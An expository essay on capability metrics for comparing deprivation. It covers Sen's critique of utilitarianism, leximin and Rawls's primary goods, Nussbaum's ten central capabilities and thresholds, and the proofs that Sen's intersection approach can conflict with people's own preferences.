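# Capability Metrics for Comparing Deprivation Across People

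## What capability metrics compare, and why Sen rejected utility

The capability approach is a framework in philosophy and economics for judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and to be, such as whether they can eat well, move about, read, hold a job, or take part in the life of the place where they live. Older frameworks compare people by their happiness or the satisfaction of their desires, which economists call utility, or by the income and goods they hold. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the approach in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have developed it since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), it has influenced the United Nations' yearly Human Development Reports and work on public health, education and disability.

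A capability metric lets a researcher or an official say that one person is more deprived than another, meaning that more of what matters in a life is out of that person's reach. Building one requires a series of decisions, and people who accept Sen's argument still disagree about most of them.

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford in May 1979, Sen (1979) examined three kinds of equality that philosophers had proposed, argued that each relied on too little information, and offered a fourth.

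### One income, two people

Much of the lecture discusses one case, in which a fixed sum must be divided between two people, A and B. A is disabled and gets half as much utility as B from any given income. Both get more utility from a larger share, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. Sen gave no figures, but we can assume a total of 100 units of income, with A's utility equal to the square root of his income and B's equal to twice the square root of hers.

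A utilitarian divides income to maximize total utility. The total is largest when one more unit of income would add as much utility for A as for B, because until then, moving income to whoever would gain more from it raises the total. With these functions, B must have four times A's income, so A gets 20 and B gets 80. Their utilities are about 4.5 and 17.9, for a total of 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an equal split. A gets less utility than B from any given income, and for that reason he also receives less income.

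Sen's point applies to anyone who has less total utility and also gains less from the next unit of money. He did not claim that disabled people in general gain less from extra money, and where they gain more, a utilitarian will favour them. Rescaling the numbers so that A's gains count double does not solve the problem, because "utility" would then measure how much somebody thinks A's gains matter and would no longer describe anything about A.

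Another rule, which economists call leximin, ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the next lowest utility, and so on up. Here it equalises utility at about 8.9 each by giving 80 units to A and 20 to B, so A now gets more. But leximin ignores the size of gains and losses. It prefers utilities of 3 and 2 to utilities of 4 and 1, and also to 10 and 1. It also ignores how many people gain or lose, so one worst-off person takes priority over a billion others. Weakening the rule so that the worse-off person has priority over one other person, but not necessarily over many, does not avoid this. Sen reported a theorem showing that, given two standard technical conditions, the weaker rule already implies leximin.

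The philosopher John Rawls compared people by an index of primary goods instead of utility. These are the things he thought any rational person would want whatever their plans: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. His difference principle allows inequality in the index only where it benefits the people with least. Income is the only good at issue between A and B, and the total is fixed, so each gets 50 regardless of A's disability. Rawls defended this by warning that hard cases distract moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends well beyond hard cases, because people differ in health, climate, working conditions and even body size, and so need different amounts of the same goods.

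Leximin has favored A so far because his utility is low. Sen then supposed that A is cheerful by nature, expects little, or believes he will be rewarded after death. In the numerical example, adding a constant of about 7.1 to A's utility makes it equal to B's when each has 50. Leximin now splits the income equally. The utilitarian split stays the same, because the constant does not change how much utility A gains from the next unit of income. A still cannot walk, and none of the three rules gives him anything for his disability.

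Sen argued that if A still has a claim to help, it must rest on something that neither utility nor primary goods measure. He called this basic capability, meaning a person's ability to do certain basic things, such as move about, meet nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, or take part in the life of the community. Suppose A must spend 30 units on a wheelchair and its upkeep to get the mobility that B has for free. Equality in moving about then requires giving A 30 units before sharing the rest. This doesn't settle how to share the other 70, but if income does as much for A as for B in everything else, an equal division gives A 65 in total and B 35.

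| Rule | What it compares | A's income | B's income | A's income if he is contented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | Gain from the next unit | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Worst-off person's utility first | Level of utility | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Rawls's difference principle | Primary goods | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equality of basic capability | What each can do | 65 | 35 | 65 |

The example of the contented A counts against leximin as well as utilitarianism, because both use only facts about utility, though in different ways. Sen called this shared premise welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. Rawls had already attacked it with the example of people who enjoy discriminating against others, whose enjoyment a utilitarian has to add in. Rawls held that such pleasures are wrong in themselves, but Sen thought the argument didn't need so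 strong a claim. To reject welfarism, it is enough to count them for slightly less than an equal pleasure from a good meal. Someone who rejects welfarism can still give weight to utility, since a judgement that considers both how A feels and whether he is hungry, cold or oppressed is already non-welfarist.

Sen found in later work that people living in deprivation tend to lower their expectations to cope, so a metric of satisfaction can rank them above people who have more and expect more.

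### Functionings, capabilities and the way from one to the other

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as crossing town or being well nourished. A capability is a functioning that a person could achieve if they chose to. B may stay at home all week and still have the capability of crossing town, but A, with 20 units and no chair, lacks it however much he wants to go.

A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to them, from which they choose one. Listing opportunities separately would hide conflicts between them. Under Rawls's equal split, A has 50 units. He can buy the chair and live on 20, or stay in and live on 50. A list of his separate opportunities would include both "moving about" and "living on 50", as B's would, but only B can have them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more familiar example of a poor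 single parent who could either hold a job or look after the children properly, but not both.

Conversion factors determine which capabilities a person can get from a given income or other resource. They may be personal, like A's impairment, environmental, like kerbs and steps, or social, like custom and prejudice. A bicycle, for example, does little for a woman's mobility where custom forbids women to ride. Because of environmental factors, the cost of A's mobility depends on his town as well as his impairment. If the council builds ramps and his cost of getting about falls from 30 units to 10, equality in moving about requires a split of 55 and 45. Money cannot offset some conversion factors. If an employer will not hire a man in a wheelchair, no transfer of income will let him work there.

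Sen's best-known illustration of the gap between functioning and capability compares a person who fasts for religious or political reasons, despite having plenty of food at home, with a person who starves because there is nothing to eat. Both may be equally undernourished, and so have the same level of that functioning, but their capability sets differ because only the person who fasts could eat. Sen describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options". Many liberals also hold people responsible for their free choices, so they think the result of choosing to fast is plausibly not a matter of injustice, a position that *Capabilities and Justice* (2004) takes up.

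Sen granted that functionings are usually easier to observe than capabilities. A nurse can weigh a person, for example, but cannot observe the meals the person could have had. As a compromise, he suggested the "refined functioning", which describes what someone does together with the alternatives they had. For some people, functionings are the better measure. It makes little sense to ask whether an infant, or a man with advanced dementia, could choose to be well nourished.

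### Two objections: Dworkin's and Pogge's

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that there was a fourth option. If the capabilities to equalise include things like being happy or having self-respect, then equalising them comes close to equalising welfare, which Sen had rejected, because people differ in how easily they reach these states. If the list includes only the powers and means a person has to pursue whatever they want, then the thing to equalise is resources, provided that health and physical ability count as resources along with money, as they did for Dworkin.

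On that reading, Dworkin differs from Sen mainly in how much he would compensate people and why. Dworkin asked how much insurance people would have bought against disability before knowing whether they would become disabled. If they would have covered 20 of the 30 units that A's chair costs, A gets those 20 plus half of the remaining 80, for a total of 60, compared with 65 under Sen's approach. Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, describes the two positions as close for this reason.

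Capability theorists reject both halves of the dilemma. To the charge that their metric is really about welfare, they reply that they describe the ends in general terms, such as being mobile or literate, and leave it to each person what to do with them, so nobody has to equalise how satisfied people are with the result. To the charge that it is really about resources, they can point to the employer who will not hire A. His prejudice is neither part of A's income nor a defect in A's body, yet it limits what A can do. Pierik and Robeyns (2007), in *Resources versus Capabilities*, reject Dworkin's claim on its own terms and then look beyond them to social endowments. *Capabilities, resources, and systematic injustice* (2005) defends the opposite conclusion, using gender inequality as its case. It argues that a neglected part of Dworkin's theory, his "principle of independence", can also identify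 structural inequalities. This half of the argument remains open, but it seems clear that a metric recording only money and bodily health will miss the effect of the employer's prejudice unless its maker adds something about how other people behave.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who defends a position like Rawls's, went through Sen's reasons why equal incomes leave people unequally placed and tried to show that a careful metric of resources can absorb most of them. For example, a job at 910 dollars a month in Alaska is worse than the same job at 900 in San Diego, because heating and a warm coat cost more than the difference. Pogge agrees that Rawls's index misses this, and his remedy is to subtract the cost of the coat and the heating. The index can also count an income for less when it is low by local standards, and it can include breathable air and safe streets as resources. Pogge argues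 that if a pregnant woman needs more food, that is because two human beings have needs, and any sensible metric of resources will allow for both.

Pogge argued that society itself causes many disabilities, through childhood hunger, lack of medical care or traffic. He thinks a theory of resources accounts for these better than a capability theory does, since it treats help as redress for harm. Other differences between people were not caused by any institution, but he thinks the state can respond to these too without comparing capabilities. If traffic signals are visible but make no sound, for example, the state treats blind people worse than others, and it can make up for this by providing free guide dogs. If the signals also make a sound, justice may not require the dogs, even though blind people may still get about less well than sighted people. Any further help would then be owed out of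 humanity or solidarity. Pogge also dislikes the tone of the capability approach, which he thinks implies that women and disabled people have inferior endowments and need compensation for them.

Capability theorists have two answers to Pogge. First, they propose to compensate people for what they cannot do in a given setting, not for a missing endowment as such, and they are as free as he is to change the signals and leave the person alone. Second, they argue that he needs a fact about capability to show that a silent signal treats blind people worse, since everyone gets the same signal and the unfairness is that blind people cannot cross the road safely with it.

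This second answer is a good one, and it may settle the matter for measurement, however the debate about justice turns out. Pogge asks by what standard to judge a society's institutions. Comparing two people's deprivation is a narrower task, and there Pogge himself allows that Sen may be right about the evidence. Bias against girls within families may show up more readily in their deaths, illnesses and undernourishment than in any analysis of income. Pogge denies that this evidence shows what the injustice consists in. But a metric is a way of handling evidence, and a resource index corrected for climate, pregnancy, crime and kerbs already includes a good deal of information about what people can do.

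### The choices behind any metric

None of this yields a number, and Sen admitted in 1979 that ranking people by whole bundles of basic capabilities was a serious problem, which he left open. He added that the importance of each capability would depend on the society. Anyone who wants a usable metric has to make six choices, and comparing two people shows how much the result depends on them. Person A scores 2 out of 10 for moving about, 8 for nourishment and 5 for community life. Person C scores 8, 4 and 5.

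Designing a metric starts with choosing its space, Sen's word for the kind of thing being compared, which may be utility, resources, functionings or capabilities. In practice the choice is seldom clear-cut, because surveys measure functionings more easily than capabilities, and researchers who care about capability often have to infer it from what people actually do.

The maker of a metric then chooses its dimensions, the functionings or capabilities that count. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and refuses to trade one off against another. Sen declines to fix any list before public discussion. For purposes of political justice, Elizabeth Anderson counts only the capabilities a person needs to take part in society as a citizen. Some researchers use a statistical procedure to find the dimensions in their data. Morten Fibieger Byskov's survey of the literature found at least 14 methods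 of selecting dimensions. If the maker of the metric had left out moving about, A would have looked at least as well off as C on every remaining dimension.

Each dimension needs a deprivation cutoff, the level below which a person counts as deprived in it. If the cutoff is 5 in every dimension, A is deprived in moving about and C in nourishment. If it is 3, only A is deprived in any dimension, though neither person's life has changed. Sen thought the idea of basic capabilities was most useful for identifying deprivation, more so than for ranking standards of living from top to bottom.

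The usual way to rank people who do better on some dimensions and worse on others, known as the indexing problem, is to weight each dimension by how much it counts. Weights are unnecessary when one person has more in every dimension, which is the principle of dominance. A person with scores of 1, 7 and 4, for example, is worse off than A under any weighting. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the weights. Proposals for choosing weights include a vote, discussion in the group concerned, and statistical estimates of what each capability adds to people's satisfaction with life. The last proposal makes utility the standard for judging everything else again. Sen's intersection approach ranks people by the comparisons that hold under all reasonable weightings, but later theorists proved that it can conflict with people's own preferences.

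The comparison also depends on how the scores are combined. If they are averaged with equal weights, A gets 5 and C about 5.7, so A is worse off. Another method adds up the weights of the dimensions in which each person is deprived, which gives a deprivation score between 0 and 1. With equal weights and the cutoff at 5, A and C both score one third and tie. If nourishment has half the total weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the deprivation scores become 0.25 for A and 0.5 for C, so C is worse off. C is also worse off when the scores are averaged with those weights, at 5.25 against 5.75 for A. Unlike a count of deprivations, an average lets a high score in one dimension make up for a low one in another.

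Neither rule handles a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises, that a person without food benefits little from any other capability. A rule could multiply the scores, so that a zero in one dimension makes the total zero. Sorting people into poor and not poor also requires a poverty cutoff, the deprivation score at which a person counts as poor overall. A single number that combines the dimensions, by whatever formula, is called a composite index. A dashboard instead shows the indicators side by side without combining them, which leaves A and C unranked.

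The last choice is the unit, a person or a household. Many figures exist only for households, and dividing a household's income by the number of its members assumes that they share equally. Where the men and boys eat first, a household may have enough food in total while a daughter is underfed. Capability theorists and Pogge agree that individuals are what ultimately matter, so household figures are always a substitute for individual ones. The result also depends on the period compared. A student is poor beside a pensioner at a single moment, but there may be no difference between them over their whole lives.

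### A state and a change

All these choices produce a description of a person's situation, such as that A cannot get around or that C does not eat enough. Most measures of poverty are of this kind. But someone making a decision often needs to know what it will do to each person it affects. Affectedness is how much a decision changes a given person's life, where people treat that as a reason to give the person more or less weight in the matter.

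The most deprived person may not be the one a decision affects most. Suppose a council is about to ban electric scooters from its pavements. D relies on one, and the ban will lower her score for moving about from 9 to 6. A does not use one, and his score will stay at 2. A is far more deprived than D both before and after the ban, but the ban affects D and not him. Sen noted near the end of his lecture that an index of capabilities can be used to compare both people's levels and changes in those levels. One can ask who has the lowest index, as leximin does with utility, or judge the strength of a claim by how far meeting it would raise the person's index, as a utilitarian does with gains in utility.

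The two uses need different information. Sen noted that total utility can be observed directly, while a marginal gain in utility is "an essentially counter-factual notion", because it compares what is the case with what would otherwise have been the case. The same is true of affectedness in any space. A survey can measure how well D gets about today, but to know how much the ban affects her, someone has to estimate how she would get about without it, because no survey can observe her both with and without the ban.

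Cutoffs can also hide large losses. D's fall from 9 to 6 leaves her above the cutoff of 5, so her deprivation count does not change. A neighbour whose score falls from 5 to 4 becomes deprived in that dimension, which adds its full weight to the count, even though D lost three times as much.

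## Nussbaum's ten central capabilities: thresholds without trade-offs

Martha Nussbaum makes several of the choices that Sen left open. She names the dimensions, requires a cutoff in each, takes the individual as the unit, and refuses on principle to assign weights. Her purpose also differs from his. Sen mainly wanted a better way to compare how well people's lives go, whereas Nussbaum wants to establish what a state owes each of its citizens if it is to be even minimally just. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and answers with ten "central capabilities":

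1. Life: living to a normal age, and not in a state so reduced that life is no longer worth living.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and decent shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault (at home as well as outside it), and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of an adequate education, and with freedom of speech and worship.
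5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having their respect as an equal, which rules out discrimination by race, sex, caste or religion.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
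10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Each of these capabilities has an internal and an external part, so two people can fall short on the same one for different reasons. One person may have learned to argue about politics but live under a government that jails critics, while another may live in an open democracy but lack the schooling to follow a debate. Nussbaum calls the learned ability an internal capability, and the ability together with the conditions for using it a combined capability. In her account, the state owes people combined capabilities.

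### Why these ten

Nussbaum does not derive the list from human nature. People are born with the potential for cruelty as well as for reading, and nobody thinks a child is harmed by never learning to humiliate others. Nor does a child lose much by never learning to whistle a tune while standing on her head. Someone has to judge which abilities matter, and Nussbaum judges by whether a life without them would still be worthy of human dignity. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she relied in the early 1990s on an account of essential human traits, and moved to dignity later.)

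Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea and that no one can work out from it alone which capabilities belong on the list. The case for each item has to come from its connections with the others. If someone doubts that play belongs, she points to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework and care. This double day harms their health and leaves them less chance to keep up friendships or take part in politics. She adds that play is part of a worthwhile life in its own right. Judging by dignity can also lead to a different conclusion from judging by satisfaction. A child with Down syndrome might be content without an education, but Nussbaum holds that failing to develop the child's mind is still a wrong.

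Her other argument is that people who disagree about what life is for could still agree on the list. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, borrows from Rawls the idea of a "module", a set of political principles that a Catholic, a Hindu and an atheist could each accept and connect to their own beliefs. The list makes no claims about God or the soul, and it protects the freedoms of conscience, speech and association that let such people live together. Because the argument is about what people could accept, a survey that found many of them rejecting an item would not refute it. Nussbaum holds that justification in general depends on the quality of the argument, because unjust conditions can distort people's preferences.

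### A threshold in each, and no exchange between them

For each capability there is a threshold, a minimum level that the state must secure for everyone. It works as a deprivation cutoff, except that a person below it is a victim of injustice as well as badly off. (Mexico's poverty law also ties its cutoffs to rights.)

Nussbaum (2014), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, lets each nation set its own threshold levels, provided they are demanding but not impossible. Her example is schooling in India, which made education an enforceable constitutional right in 2010 although many of its schools were in no condition to provide it. She thinks this was reasonable because some states, particularly Kerala and Tamil Nadu, had already come close to enrolling every child in elementary school.

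Threshold levels also change over time. Someone with only the elementary schooling that Adam Smith admired in eighteenth-century Scotland would be shut out of most jobs today. Two people with the same schooling may fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they live in different countries or decades, so counts of people below it aren't directly comparable between countries. Nussbaum would like the thresholds to converge, with richer nations helping poorer ones, but without overriding a nation's own democratic decisions. She now allows much less variation on free speech. She once thought Germany's history justified its ban on antisemitic publications, but campaigns in India against books about Hinduism persuaded her that censors would abuse any such exception.

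A state can't make up for a shortfall in one capability with a surplus in another, or with money, which rules out averaging a person's scores across capabilities. Someone whose government has violated her religious freedom has a complaint even if she is rich, healthy and safe.

If every threshold is 5, A and C from the previous section both have a claim on the state, A because he scores 2 in moving about and C because he scores 4 in nourishment. Nussbaum's structure does not rank these claims. A is three points short and C only one, but the points measure different things, and treating them as equal would mean choosing weights. Even counting shortfalls treats each capability as equally important, so her approach does not support saying that someone below three thresholds is worse off than someone below one. It still allows ranking by dominance and comparisons within a single capability. For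 example, a person with a mobility score of 1 is further below that threshold than A.

This limit is partly deliberate. In 2003 Nussbaum offered the list for comparing quality of life as well as for writing constitutions, but by 2011 she said that her theory of justice gives no comprehensive assessment of quality of life, even for making comparisons.

Nussbaum's theory does make one kind of comparison between different capabilities. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little to keep the vote. Nussbaum nevertheless holds that taking away the vote is an injustice and the helmet law is not, however much each group would pay. In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique, Stein (2009) takes her to mean that any claim below a threshold beats any claim above one. He argues that this is still a common scale, though a crude one, because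 it ranks a small gain in one capability over a large gain in another whenever the small gain falls below the threshold and the large one above it. His argument seems logically right. The rule also means that the scooter ban of the previous section wrongs the neighbour who falls from 5 to 4, while D, who falls from 9 to 6, suffers a loss but is not wronged.

### When not everyone can reach every threshold

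Nussbaum's example of a conflict between capabilities is a poor family in the Indian state of Gujarat that keeps a child out of school because it can't survive without the child's wages. She rejects the economist's question of how much schooling is worth how much food, because each capability matters in itself and the family has a right to both.

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates two questions about such a situation. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrong. For this family, none is. She thinks the tragic question is worth facing because it turns attention to how the choice arose and how a society might spare people from it. The Indian states that did best on enrolment gave schools flexible hours, in several sessions, and served a nutritious midday meal. From 2001, India's Supreme Court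 ordered schools across the country to serve the meal, with guidelines for calories and protein, to give parents a reason to send their children to class instead of to work. A planner who only weighed schooling against wages might have settled for the least bad compromise without looking for a way to avoid the choice.

But the parents still had to decide what to do before the meals arrived, and the theory gives them little guidance. Officials with fixed budgets face the same problem. Suppose a council can afford either A's wheelchair or C's food, but not both. Whichever it buys, Nussbaum would say that it has failed to do justice to the other person. Stein quotes her as saying that, once a nation cannot secure every capability, what to do next is "a purely practical question". Her one piece of guidance is to prefer the measure that also promotes other capabilities. If the chair would let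 A work and see friends, and the food would only nourish C, that favours the chair. If the food would also let C work, she gives no further rule for choosing.

Nussbaum treats these conflicts as a sign that something has gone wrong in a society. Stein replies that they are permanent, and his argument is hard to answer in health care. Some people will not live to a normal age whatever anyone spends on them, but another hospital or research project could always improve their chances a little. If claims below the threshold have absolute priority, helping these people could take all the money now spent on anyone above it. Nussbaum might avoid this by lowering the threshold for people with severe impairments, but she refuses. Writing about Sesha, a woman with a severe intellectual disability, she accepts that no effort would bring her to every threshold. She still wants a single standard for everyone,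 because a separate one would give governments an easy excuse not to try. She asks society to bring Sesha as close to that standard as possible and to provide the rest through a guardian.

Nussbaum's worry about excuses is a good reason to use one standard when describing who is deprived, but a weaker reason to have no rule about whom to help first. Stein finds that in practice Nussbaum tends to decide such cases by where help would do the most good. A state could use the common threshold to measure what it has failed to provide and still adopt a separate, open rule for dividing its resources.

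### Whether to fix a list at all

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, accepts lists of capabilities but objects to a single canonical list that theorists draw up in advance, for every purpose, without public discussion. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every evaluation, whatever the circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and elementary education, and nobody had reason to list access to the internet, which now matters a great deal to Indians. Public argument also changes what people notice, as when feminist economists showed the importance of freedom from fixed family roles.

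Sen likewise thinks the weights given to capabilities should depend on people's circumstances. The ability to eat well should count for more where people are dying of hunger, and the ability to find shelter may count for more where they are fed but homeless. Neither can always come first, because then the smallest gain in one would outweigh any gain in the other.

Nussbaum replies that Sen needs a list once he talks about justice, because some freedoms conflict with others. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air, and laws against marital rape take away a freedom that husbands long enjoyed. A theory that simply favours more freedom gives no basis for choosing between such freedoms. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom, like male strength, is good in itself though people may use it badly. She found this unconvincing, since the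 freedom to put up a sign excluding Black customers is unjust by definition, not only in its use.

Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has revised it, and Sen calls it extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation. They still disagree about whether a philosopher may defend a list to a country that hasn't accepted it. Nussbaum thinks so, because a government's refusal to recognise girls' right to an education doesn't justify denying them one. Sen would also let outsiders join the argument, but he wants the list to depend on how the argument goes.

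Neither position is much help in designing a survey, and the economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposed a procedure instead. Researchers should write down their list, defend it, and explain the method that produced it. The list should be as general or specific as its use requires. If data are scarce, researchers should first draw up the list they would ideally want, and then the one they can measure, so that readers can see what is missing. The list should leave out nothing important and contain no item that reduces to another. Robeyns's work on gender shows how the choice of list affects the results. Women are worse off than men on almost all the usual measures, but the picture is less uniform when the list includes social relationships and the chance to care for others in person.

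### Paternalism, and measuring what people could do

Nussbaum's list of what a life worthy of dignity requires is open to the charge of paternalism. She replies that the state must provide each capability but leave people free to decline the functioning. The Amish, for example, can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their belief that it is wrong for them to take part in politics. Similarly, she thinks a government should make good health possible without forcing anyone to live healthily. Richard Arneson, a philosopher who also works with capabilities, disagrees and would have the state push people into healthy habits.

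Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them, with narrow exceptions. Children must go to school, because adults can't choose freely unless they have learned how. A state may not offer its citizens the option of being humiliated, even if some would accept it for a small payment. This freedom answers individuals' objections well, but it is a weaker answer to a society that objects to an item on the list itself. She answers such a society by arguing that believing a principle is justified everywhere doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. She would permit military or economic sanctions only for grave crimes against humanity.

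The same reply makes deprivation harder to measure. An Amish farmer who stays home on election day and a woman whose husband threatens to beat her if she leaves the house both appear in the records as non-voters. Nussbaum herself infers from high turnout in Gujarat that people there have the capability to vote, and says it is hard to see how else to find out.

One alternative is to ask people about their capabilities. The economist Paul Anand and his co-authors wrote survey questions to fit the headings of Nussbaum's list and put them to about a thousand adults in Britain. For the capability of life, they asked what age people expected to reach, given their family history, diet and health. For bodily integrity, one question was how safe people felt walking alone near home after dark. Answers in many areas of life, not only money, were related to life satisfaction, and the pattern was broadly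 similar for men and women.

This suggests that the headings cover things that matter to people, though the test relies on satisfaction, the standard Sen had rejected. His doubt about lowered expectations also applies to some of the questions. Someone from a district where most men die at 60 may expect to die at 60 and not consider it a deprivation.

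## Sen's intersection approach and the proof that it conflicts with preferences

Nussbaum's theory leaves A, who gets about badly, and C, who eats badly, unranked. Sen is willing to weigh capabilities against one another but doubts that there is one right set of weights. He therefore ranks two people only when every reasonable set of weights puts them in the same order, and leaves other cases undecided. Economists have proved that even the most cautious of these rankings can contradict what people think of their own lives.

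### Why Rawls needed weights

The indexing problem first came up over Rawls's primary goods. The economist Kenneth Arrow saw that they were appealing because nobody has to ask how much pleasure different people get from them. One person may be satisfied with water and soy flour while another is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs, but Rawls counts them as equally well off if their incomes are equal.

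This works as long as there is only one good. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) considered a haemophiliac who needs about 4,000 dollars' worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. An equal income does not make him equally well off, so Rawls would have to add health to his list of primary goods. Someone must then decide how much income makes up for how much ill health, and people disagree about that just as they do about claret. With more than one primary good, Arrow wrote, finding an index is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability with which we started". He added that if Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, a utilitarian could do the same.

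Rawls tried to limit the need for weights, as Fleurbaey (2006) explains in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. Rawls gave everyone the same basic liberties, so these need no weights. His difference principle concerns the least advantaged group, and people above that group often have more of every unequally distributed good, so weights are needed only within the group. To find them, Rawls proposed asking which combination of goods a representative member would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates. He later described the choice of an index as "a moral and practical problem" and denied that it was an attempt to measure anything psychological.

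### Arneson's dilemma

In 1990 Richard Arneson argued that either way of choosing the weights would defeat Rawls's purpose. Suppose that two people's lives differ only in mobility and education, and that each life is represented by a pair of scores (m, e), where m is mobility and e is education. Person 1 cares more about education and values a life at m + 3e. Person 2 cares more about mobility and values it at 3m + e.

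An index that gives everyone the same weights applies somebody else's idea of a good life to at least one of them, which philosophers call perfectionism. Taking the weights from a representative member of the worst-off group does not avoid this, because people whose preferences are not representative can still object. If the index instead uses each person's own weights, each score is the value that person puts on her own life. Comparing two people's scores then means comparing how well their lives satisfy their preferences, which is the welfarism that Rawls and Sen both rejected.

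One response is to accept a little perfectionism. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, argues that liberal theory cannot answer Sen's criticism of primary goods while remaining neutral, in the conventional sense, between ideas of the good life. The economist John Roemer thought Arneson had overlooked a third option, an index that ranks each person's possible lives in the order that person would, without using information about how satisfied the person is. Roemer did not say how to build one.

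### Ranking only where the weights agree

Sen's approach ranks one person above another only if that person comes out ahead under every weighting that people could reasonably defend. A is four points ahead of C in nourishment and six points behind in moving about, so A comes out ahead if nourishment counts for more than one and a half times as much as moving about. If everyone agrees that it counts for at least twice as much, the approach ranks A above C without anyone having to settle the exact figure. If some people think it counts for twice as much and others think the two count equally, the approach does not rank A and C.

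The intersection approach can also rank lives when neither is better in every respect. Person 1 values the life (6, 4) at 18 and the life (2, 5) at 17, while Person 2 values them at 22 and 11. Both prefer the first life, although it has less education (4 rather than 5). Anyone whose weights lie between theirs would prefer it too.

The more weightings count as reasonable, the fewer people the approach can rank. If every positive weighting counts, it can rank people only by dominance. Every version of the approach therefore includes dominance, which Sen explicitly endorsed in 1992.

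Sen acknowledged that such a ranking would have many gaps, and *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) makes the same point. If people's scores on Nussbaum's ten capabilities were unrelated, one person would dominate the other in only about one in 512 randomly chosen pairs. The actual share would be higher, because people who do badly in one dimension often do badly in others. Sen was willing to accept the gaps as long as the remaining rankings were sound.

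### A comparison that runs in a circle

Now suppose that person 1 and person 2 could each live in one of two states. In state X, person 1 has (4, 4) and person 2 has (3, 3). In state Y, person 1 has (1, 5) and person 2 has (2, 6).

Person 1 values her life at 4 + 12 = 16 in X and 1 + 15 = 16 in Y. Person 2 values his at 9 + 3 = 12 in X and 6 + 6 = 12 in Y. Both are indifferent between the two states, so if we respect their preferences, each is as well off in X as in Y.

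In X, however, person 1 has more mobility and more education than person 2, so by dominance she is better off than he is. In Y he has more of both, so by dominance he is better off than she is. Putting these together:

1. Person 1 in X is better off than person 2 in X, by dominance.
2. Person 2 in X is as well off as person 2 in Y, by his own preferences.
3. Person 2 in Y is better off than person 1 in Y, by dominance.
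4. Person 1 in Y is as well off as person 1 in X, by her own preferences.

So person 1 is better off in X than she is in X, which is impossible. The intersection approach leads to the same contradiction whichever weights it admits, because (4, 4) ranks above (3, 3) and (2, 6) ranks above (1, 5) under all of them.

The conflict does not depend on the exact ties. If Y instead gives person 1 (1, 5.1) and person 2 (2, 5.9), person 1 prefers Y, at 16.3 against 16, and person 2 prefers X, at 12 against 11.9. Person 1 still dominates person 2 in X, and person 2 still dominates person 1 in Y, so every step of the circle is now a strict improvement.

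Decancq and colleagues present the conflict as one between dominance and the principle that, when comparing two possible situations of the same person, we should follow that person's own ranking of them. The second principle is a weak requirement, since it involves no comparisons between people and no information about how happy they are. By preferences, they mean people's well-informed and considered views about a good life, not every purchase or impulse.

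The contradiction arises because dominance ignores whether people have the things that matter to them. In Y, person 2 has more of everything than person 1, but most of what he has is education, which he cares less about. He would give up three of his six units of education to gain one unit of mobility.

### How general the conflict is

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a version of this conflict in Rawls's theory in 1979. Later work showed that the conflict does not depend on unusual preferences or a careless choice of numbers. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, proved that the intersection approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. This principle says that if everyone prefers one state to another, the preferred state is better. A companion principle says that if everyone is indifferent between two states, they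 are equally good.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, considered a government that uses dominance to decide who should give to whom. Under their rule, if one person has at least as much of everything as another, and more of something, a transfer between them that narrows the gap without reversing it makes society better. This rule is compatible with the Pareto principle when everyone has the same preferences, but when two people's preferences differ, no consistent ranking of states can satisfy both the rule and the principle. The table adds two states to the example to show how this happens.

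| State | Person 1 has | Person 2 has | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | 16 | 12 |
| W | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 14 | 14 |
| Z | (0.5, 4.5) | (2.5, 6.5) | 14 | 14 |
| Y | (1, 5) | (2, 6) | 16 | 12 |

Starting in X, a government moves half a unit of each good from person 1 to person 2, producing W. Person 1 had more of everything, so this is an improvement under the rule. Both people are indifferent between W and Z, so W and Z are equally good. In Z, person 2 has more of everything, so moving half a unit of each good from person 2 to person 1 is also an improvement, and it produces Y. Both people are indifferent between Y and X, so Y and X are equally good. X would therefore have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

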